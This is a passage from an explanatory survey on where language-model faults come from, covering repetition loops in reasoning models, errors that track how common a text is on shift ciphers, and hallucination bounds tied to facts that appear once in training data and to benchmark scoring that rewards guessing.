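Marks and colleagues accept part of the argument about scale, since they expect much larger post-training to make models less like their base models and give behaviour that doesn't come from personas more chance to develop. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches new abilities. One study found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they saw no sign that the theory had become a worse guide, but they describe this as an intuition. Developers could partly check it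 by giving each new model the openings of a few thousand ordinary documents, without a template, and measuring how far its predictions differ from its base model's.

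## Repetition loops

A model can also fail to finish a reply because it repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Base models did this often in 2019. Later instruction-tuned assistants did it much less, but the fault returned in models trained to reason at length before they answer. This could be the old habit coming back, or later training could have created a new one that looks the same.

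### Loops in early language models

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They generated the rest with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. The text soon began repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. When they sampled from the model's full probability distribution instead, the loops went away but the text became incoherent.

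A model trained to predict human writing gives its highest probabilities to loops that no human would write, because people regularly choose words to which the model gives low probability, while in a loop every next word is nearly certain. Holtzman and colleagues found that loops also strengthen themselves, since a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones. Their remedy, top-p sampling, left the model's probabilities unchanged.

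Repetition loops come partly from the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) report in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that looping correlates strongly with the amount of repetition in the training data. Looping fell sharply when they reduced the models' attention to repeated words during training.

As models improved, they looped less but made up more answers. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than exist, for example by starting a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Small models and those early in pretraining mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger models and those with more pretraining made up new ones. Instruction tuning also reduced repetition and increased invention on average. Even the best models went back to repeating themselves within a single output once they ran out of correct answers and then plausible inventions.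 Looping was therefore suppressed in these assistants rather than erased, since a long enough list could bring it back.

### The return of loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

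With greedy decoding, a 1.5B version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32B version in 37%. Both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had learned to reason by imitating text written by that stronger model. Another distilled model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the excess to errors in what the student learned. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

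Phi-4-reasoning was the exception, looping more on easy problems. It often found the answer, began to present it, and then repeated remarks such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. The same model reached the length limit on every random prompt in the tests by Eshra and colleagues described earlier.

The instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models barely looped on the same contest problems, even though their outputs counted as loops after only 10 repeats instead of 20.

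### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors could cause loops. In one, a model chooses at each point in a solution between a useful step, such as the next line of a proof, and an easy one, such as restating what it has already established. Restating only requires copying, but the right useful step depends on details of the problem that a small model may not pick up.

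Suppose there are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct step. In the training text, the writer takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and repeats something with probability $p$. A student that can't distinguish between the situations has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for repeating and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the useful steps. Its average next-token loss is

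$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum, the ratios $p/q_0$ and $\frac{1-p}{n\,q_i}$ must therefore all equal the same constant, and adding up the probabilities shows that this constant is 1. The solution is

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

If $p = 0.3$ and the student can't tell five useful steps apart, repeating keeps its probability of 0.3, while each useful step gets a fifth of the remaining 0.7, or 0.14. In the training text, the correct step is more than twice as likely as repeating, but repeating is the student's most likely single choice, so greedy decoding repeats. The student's next choice is then much the same. At this value of $p$, three indistinguishable steps would be enough, since each would get only 0.23.

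The student reaches the lowest loss possible given what it can distinguish. It does this by spreading probability across several possible next tokens, and greedy decoding from that distribution then produces a loop.

Pipis and colleagues tested whether a real network behaves this way by adapting a task from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). The task uses a star graph, in which several chains of nodes lead out from a central root. The model gets a shuffled list of the links and a goal at the end of one chain, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. The first step is hard because the model must work out which chain contains the goal. After that, each node has only one onward link, which the model can look up. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained to predict the next token learned the lookups early but never learned the first step,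 though they were large enough to represent the solution. The models gave each chain about the same probability.

Pipis and colleagues put a start node before the root and trained a small model on walks that went back to the start 30% of the time. With five long chains and greedy decoding, it tended to bounce between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, well below the 20% expected from guessing. With shorter chains, which make the first step easier to learn, the loops disappeared. (They later retrained these small models because their code hadn't masked the padding tokens, but the main conclusions held.)

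Some loops in real models look similar. On a problem about arranging twelve letters in pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. Another model judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's. This fits the explanation, but a single problem can't show that hedging between steps caused the gap.

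### Errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks pick one of the five chains at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect model would give each chain a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but these errors were correlated over time, so a chain that was slightly more probable than the others on one visit to the start tended to remain so on the next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable chain, so the model kept searching the same one or two chains and reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

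The model might just have been copying its own last move. To check this, Pipis and colleagues also looked at its second most likely move, which greedy decoding never takes. That move stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, so copying can't be the whole explanation. The greedy loops disappeared when the training walks were slightly biased toward chains not yet tried.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, identified the resulting contradiction and started again.

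Whatever starts a loop, repetition makes it harder to leave, as it did in GPT-2. A model can learn this from very little training data. When one in a thousand training walks was an endless loop, the small model's probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 the longer it had been looping. Some web pages repeat the same words many times, so pretraining could easily teach a large model the same thing.

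### What a higher temperature does

Temperature changes how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. As $T$ approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding. In the example with one repeating step at 0.3 and five useful steps at 0.14, applying the formula to whole steps gives:

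| Temperature | Chance of repeating | Chance of the correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

At temperature 1, the model soon leaves the loop, but it still hasn't learned which step to take. It takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in the training text.

In a version of the star-graph test where the training walks sometimes tried wrong chains, the model's outputs at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When the only problem was the small correlated errors, its outputs were about as long as a perfect learner's, so raising the temperature fixed the problem almost completely. The OpenThinker students seem closer to the first case, because they rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher.

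### Loops in the models of 2026

Loops still occur in leading assistants. A user of Cursor's command-line agent reports in *"are" you chewing my tokens?* that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the word "are" about a thousand times in a row during a long thinking session in the spring of 2026. A reply calls this a known issue, seen before in DeepSeek and Codex models, and suggests interrupting the model and retrying. Neither post identifies a cause. Repeating a single word doesn't look much like rechecking a hard step, and it might also result from a server fault like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's replies.

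Google's open Gemma 4 models loop more predictably, usually on long factual lists. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest model, E2B, looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". Ivgi and colleagues had found that older models also repeated themselves when they ran out of facts.

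A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token already used. But programs and lists have to repeat some tokens. With a strong penalty, Gemma 4 E4B ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task. In one of them, it replaced the Rust command `writeln!` with an invented one, `writable!`.

Lazaridis and colleagues instead edited the models' weights directly. They looked for layers that strongly affected the probability of the next token in a loop, ranked the neurons in those layers by their estimated effect, and tested edits to the top candidates on complete replies. In E4B, they set the output weights of three neurons to zero. In E2B, they reversed the effect of one neuron and amplified another. In the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, they switched off three experts.

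They then tested the edits with new random seeds and six prompts that they hadn't used to choose them. Each model produced 96 replies before its edit and 96 after:

| Model | Edited parts | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| Total | | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 |

The results for E4B and 31B are the most convincing, because the chosen edits beat all five random edits of the same size in E4B and in 31B with thinking turned on. In the 26B model, the chosen edits did no better than random ones. The evidence is narrow, since every loop occurred on four prompts that reworded the original ones. The single-neuron edit in the title removed all 13 loops in the tests used to select it, but on the new prompts it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4. The neuron rankings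 also varied greatly between loops, so there is little reason to think that the edits removed a single looping mechanism.

When Lazaridis and colleagues let the models write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the improvement held in the two smaller models. In the two larger ones, the remaining failures shifted towards endless self-correction. The 31B model could spend thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire*, rejecting its answer, writing that it was looping and starting again. The edit had made it less likely to repeat the same words, but it still couldn't recall the title.

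### Training against loops

A more direct approach is to train the model not to start a loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* adapts a method that *Antislop* introduced to reduce overused phrases. The model first generates replies at low temperature, and software searches them for loops. At the point where the first repeat begins, the token that the model chose becomes the rejected token $r$. Up to 20 other tokens that it considered plausible there become the preferred set $C$. Training then raises the scores of the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, gives the main part of the loss for one example as

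$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} w_c \log\left(1+e^{\,\varepsilon-(z_c-z_r)}\right)$$

where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the scores that go into the softmax. The weight $w_c$ falls to zero once a preferred token leads the rejected one by the margin $\varepsilon$. A separate term keeps the scores of other tokens close to where they were. The method doesn't teach the model which step is correct, only to prefer other plausible continuations over starting the repeat.

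In an early version of a 2.6B-parameter model, Liquid AI reduced the share of replies that looped from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Longer training often created new loops.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared this method with their own edits on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 new prompts. By Liquid AI's test for loops, the original model looped on 181 prompts, the edited model on 104, and the preference-trained model on none. But on 113 of those 181 prompts, the preference-trained model's replies still ran to the length limit. Across all 400 prompts, 95 of the original model's replies ended by themselves, compared with 166 after the edit and 189 after preference training. The two methods were therefore much closer on finishing replies than on removing repetition.

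Preference training also needs enough loops to learn from. Lazaridis and colleagues collected 20,000 training pairs for Qwen, but the same procedure produced only 2,080 for Gemma 4 E4B. Training on those pairs left the number of loops at 18 of 96, while the three-neuron edit had reduced it to 2.

### Old habit or new fault?

The best evidence on where the loops come from is a comparison between base models and models with different kinds of later training. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as high-precision arithmetic and logic puzzles. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of statements. Some of their results are:

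| Model | Later training | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-base | None | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitating a reasoning model | 19.1% | 37.1% |

Statement loops, in which a model keeps returning to the same argument, seem to come from reasoning training. They are rare in the base model and common in the model trained by imitation. Duan and colleagues also found that the meaning of the sentences started to repeat before the wording did, often after a run of words like "But" and "Wait". Reasoning traces contain a lot of the rechecking that these words introduce, so a student model can easily fall back on it. Part of the difference between the two models may come from length, since models that write more have more chances to get stuck.

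Digit loops are a better candidate for a leftover from pretraining, because they are about as common in the Qwen3 base model as in its finished version. But later training can affect them. In Gemma 2 27B, they rose from 13.5% in the base model to 25.0% after instruction tuning. Closed models had them too. Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on looped on 4.7% of the problems, almost always in digits.

Two developers have published loop rates for successive stages of training. The figures for *Jais 3* are averages over six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, while those in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* are for one small model:

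| Stage | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | Jais 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 15.7% | 8.2% |
| After instruction tuning | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| After preference training | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Liquid AI's model had already trained on reasoning traces, and the Jais models started from finished assistants, so neither series starts from an ordinary base model. Still, imitating good examples didn't remove loops, and it made them more common in the Jais models. Training that penalised loops made them rare. Reinforcement learning without such a penalty may do little to reduce them. Pipis and colleagues found similar loop rates in Phi-4-reasoning and in a version with some additional reinforcement learning.

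I think later training creates most of the statement loops in reasoning models, although it builds on a tendency from pretraining to continue any repetition already under way. Next-token training could still be a cause, because a distilled model learns from its teacher's reasoning with the same loss that pretraining uses. The calculation with five indistinguishable steps applies to that loss at any stage.

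The low final rates also count against the idea that these loops are permanent. The Jais models' rate fell to 0.6%, even at temperatures chosen to provoke looping, and reinforcement learning after the preference training didn't bring the loops back. These results don't show that the habit is erased, because that would require deliberately trying to restore it and failing.

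## Errors that depend on how common a text or fact is

Next-token training may also cause errors that, unlike repetition loops, look like ordinary mistakes. A model that has learned which sentences people tend to write may give a likely answer instead of the correct one, or invent an answer about a fact that its training text never mentioned. Researchers predicted both faults from the training objective, so these faults are better candidates for a lasting effect of pretraining than most of those described so far.

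### A cipher with one right answer

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13 moves each letter 13 places, so "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Moving each letter back 13 places gives "chanted", which is the only correct answer regardless of how often people write that word.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023) predicted that how common a text is would affect a language model's output. In one of their tests, GPT-4 had to decode a rot-13 sentence saying that some names "were chanted for security reasons". It replaced "chanted" with the more common word "changed". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13, where "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq".

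Their argument uses Bayes' rule. If $s$ is the coded sentence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{changed}\mid s)}{P(\text{chanted}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{changed})}{P(s\mid\text{chanted})}\times\frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{chanted})}$$

The last ratio compares how common the two sentences are in ordinary text, and the ratio before it compares how well they explain the coded letters. For a perfect decoder, that ratio is zero because "changed" can't produce these letters, so the last ratio makes no difference. But a language model rarely rules out "changed" completely, so the last ratio can still affect its answer.

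Suppose a model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" over "changed" by 100 to 1, but "changed" is 400 times as common in such a sentence. The model then gives the wrong answer four times the probability of the right one. If it read the letters a hundred times more reliably, it would give the right answer 25 times the probability of the wrong one. It would still make an error if the right answer were 50,000 times less common than its rival. Better models should therefore make fewer errors of this kind, and the remaining errors should be concentrated where the right answer is least common.

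The argument also predicts more errors on rare tasks, because a model with little training on a task will process the input less reliably. McCoy and colleagues expected unusual inputs to matter less, since networks can often handle inputs they haven't seen before.

### How large the effect was

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on 11 simple tasks, most with 100 examples per condition. They took likely sentences from a news service, made less likely ones by swapping in unexpected words that kept the sentences grammatical, and made very unlikely ones by shuffling the words of those altered sentences. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

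Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

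Unlikely answers significantly lowered accuracy in all but two combinations of model and task. The choice of cipher mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, but under 3% with any other shift. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A model that can't get anything useful from the letters can rely only on its knowledge of common text.

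McCoy and colleagues tested these models only after post-training, so the link to pretraining rests on the close match between the errors and the frequencies in web text. But the models' post-training data may well have had similar frequencies.

The two effects also have somewhat different causes. GPT-4 was better at rot-13 than rot-12 because of what people post online, so different training text could have reversed the result. The pull towards likely sentences comes more from the training objective, though McCoy and colleagues expect it in any system that models the distribution of text, even one that doesn't predict one token at a time.

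### The gap in a reasoning model

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in preview in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. On shift ciphers, o1 was still more accurate when the answer was more likely, scoring 92% on the most likely answers and 47% on the least likely. Its accuracy on the least likely answers was nearly as high as GPT-4's had been on the most likely.

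The penalty for rare tasks almost disappeared in o1. It scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% when using the first letters. But the tests may have become too easy, since o1 still did worse on the rare versions of some harder tasks. It was better at sorting a list into alphabetical order than into reverse order when every word began with "i", and better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12 when the answers were less likely.

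OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied how likely the answer was, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more on second-letter acronyms, even though its accuracy hardly changed. Token counts can therefore be evidence that a task is harder for a model even when its accuracy no longer drops.

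McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias might arise because the model drifts towards likely text while writing its reasoning, or because it favours a line of reasoning that leads to a plausible-looking answer.

### Ciphers in 2025 and 2026

There are fewer tests of newer models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that its method for generating task instructions automatically helped more on uncommon shifts than on common ones. But the reasoning models the method helped were weaker ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low effort. The paper also traces some of GPT-4o's errors with a shift of 10 to a simpler problem: the model often put "s" and "t" in the wrong places in the alphabet.

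*Rashid* (2026) found a stronger sign of the old bias in GPT-5.1, which had to decipher a text and then translate it into English. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, GPT-5.1 consistently identified it as English, although an English text wouldn't have needed translating. If the script wasn't Latin, it described the cipher as mapping English words or characters onto that script. This resembles GPT-4 falling back on Hamlet, because English is the most common language in most training text. The tests differ, though, because GPT-5.1 had to work out the cipher as well as apply it.

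By the autumn of 2026, models could solve much harder ciphers. In October, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people using GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's models had solved dozens of historical ones. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that most of them had been solved since mid-September. The engineer Carter Church took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using Astra.

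The 1809 letter tested more than text prediction. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, Astra found a partial key that nobody had connected with the letter, then wrote a program to search for the rest. McCoy and colleagues had noted in 2024 that GPT-4 seemed to do much better on their tasks when it could run code. A preference for likely text also helps when nobody knows the key, because a decryption that reads like ordinary French is more credible than one that doesn't. The same preference causes errors only when the rule is known and the right answer is unusual text.

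There is now little doubt that models can decode a shift cipher, but it is unclear whether they still find unlikely answers harder. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of likely and unlikely answers for the leading models of 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have a different weakness, which Apple researchers had reported in earlier reasoning models. A new test would need to disable code execution, use passages long enough to produce some errors, and count reasoning tokens as well as correct answers.

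### Facts that appear only once

A question about someone's birthday, unlike a coded sentence, doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true.

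A language model could avoid stating anything false by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting only true documents from its training text. But either kind of model would be poor at predicting new text, so next-token training wouldn't normally produce one.

The proof turns a text generator into a judge of whether statements are true. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the items in a test come from the distribution of true training text, and the other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. The judge accepts a statement if the language model's probability of generating it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

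$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The fraction is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold.

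If the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge can also reject true statements. The rejected statements' share of the true text is twice their share of the test. If the model is calibrated, the share of its own output that falls below the threshold equals their share of the true text. True statements below the threshold can make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of all the model's output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

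Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Take the set $T$ of statements above the threshold, multiply all their probabilities by a number $s$, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Writing $\hat p$ for the model's probabilities and $p$ for those of the training text, the part of the loss that depends on $s$ has the derivative

$$\frac{d}{ds}\Big[-p(T)\log s+\log\big(s\,\hat p(T)+1-\hat p(T)\big)\Big]_{s=1}=\hat p(T)-p(T)$$

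The size of this derivative is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change hasn't finished learning.

To see how many hallucinations this implies, imagine a text that mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and the birthdays of two people with local obituaries once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of facts that appear only once. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, there is also roughly a 20% chance that the next mention from the same source will be of someone whose birthday the text never gave. The model can only guess that birthday, and will nearly always guess wrong. It may still be right about the two people mentioned once, who are counted only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing.

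Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. For random facts of this kind, the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;f_1-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $f_1$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 100 million examples, a share of 20% and 364 wrong dates, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in the larger case, so the bound can't be much improved there.

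*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model gives them about as often as they appear in the text, but not necessarily when the model lacks the fact.

### What the bound leaves out

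The bound is zero for national capitals because training text mentions each of them many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But it explains little about invented references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination, since most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way of storing titles. They give a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's answer that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The model processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, correctly counts one D.

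The 2025 preprint applies the proof to any model fitted to the distribution of text, not just those trained on next-token prediction, so it would also cover a well-calibrated model that learned by filling in blanks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the updated version in *Nature*, emphasizes next-word prediction more, but the theorem is the same. By the definitions used earlier, this fault comes from the objective, but from a feature that other objectives share.

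The assumptions are also simple. Every fact is random and has one correct wording, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the work as entirely theoretical. The *Nature* paper cites a later experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training text.

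*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a more pessimistic theoretical result. It considers an algorithm that sees strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. For some collections of languages, an adversary can choose the language and the order of the strings so that the algorithm never produces a correct one. This worst case was built for a proof, and it is weak evidence of how often an assistant will make up a fact such as a person's birthday.

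### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues don't think assistants have to hallucinate. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to every other question and never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, so the bound wouldn't apply. Post-training can also make a language model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

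Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could still score an admission of uncertainty below an answer with factual errors.

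Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model's chance of being right is $q$, a guess is worth $q-(1-q)L$ on average, which is positive only when

$$q>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, three points above 75%, and nine points above 90%.

The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an explanation of the scoring:

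| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that wrong answers cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that wrong answers cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the usual measure, o4-mini scores better than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini declined most questions without any special instruction, which is the best evidence here that developers can train a model to abstain. But Kalai and colleagues don't describe the training that made the difference, and the models may differ in many other ways.

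GPT-5-mini had stopped volunteering guesses, but its guessing was suppressed rather than erased, since a change of instructions brought almost all of it back. Guessing is hardly a fault when the user has asked for a best guess.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from about 30% to 20%. But right answers also fell, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank both models higher without the safeguard. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two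 instead of abstaining.

### Would better grading be enough?

The scoring argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current assistants comes from those tests. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model twice with different grading. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

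Changing the instructions didn't fully solve the problem either. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all of them abstained more. But without the safeguard, they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. They evidently couldn't judge their chances of being right well enough, or didn't act on that judgement. Training with this scoring might fix the problem, but Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts.

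Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident an answer should be. An assistant has to infer whether someone wants a guess about an acronym or a reliable load limit for a lift. Search can supply many missing facts, but OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, notes that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy can never reach 100%.

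Published hallucination rates for models from 2026 vary widely. Live in the Future, a technology site, quotes figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The site also claims that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one, which can't be right because the model answered 57% of the questions correctly. For the same reason, the 86% can't be a share of all questions. If it is a share of the 43% that the model didn't get right, the model gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or roughly two for every three correct ones. Even so, a range this wide among leading models suggests that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

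### Likely text and missing facts

The two errors need different remedies. More careful reasoning or a short program can correct a model that decodes "chanted" as "changed", because the prompt contains the information needed to decode the word. Reasoning can't recover someone's birthday if it never appeared in the training data, so the model has to look the date up or tell the user it doesn't have the answer.

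Post-training also affects the two kinds of error differently. It can teach a model to decode more reliably, which should narrow the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers but may not close it. It can't teach the model every fact missing from the pretraining text, but it can change what the model does when a fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

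The birthday test in *Embers of autoregression* connects the two lines of research. In most of the paper's tasks, an unusual input made little or no difference to accuracy. But when the input was a public figure's name and the task was to give their date of birth, all five models were much less accurate for less common names. A name doesn't reveal a date of birth, so each model's accuracy depended on how often that person appeared in its training data.

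## Habits of style and judgement traced back to the base model

Assistants favour certain words and punctuation and have predictable biases. The simplest way to trace such a habit is to compare the finished model with its base model. This shows when the habit appears, but a habit that first appears in post-training can still depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Favourite words and punctuation

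Many of the best-known habits of AI writing are rare in base models. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words of a human text, such as a news article or a film script, and had them write 500 more in the same style. The base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical constructions about as often as humans. The instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as humans. GPT-4o also used "tapestry" 155 times as often as humans, and the tuned 70B Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often. The 8B base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document.

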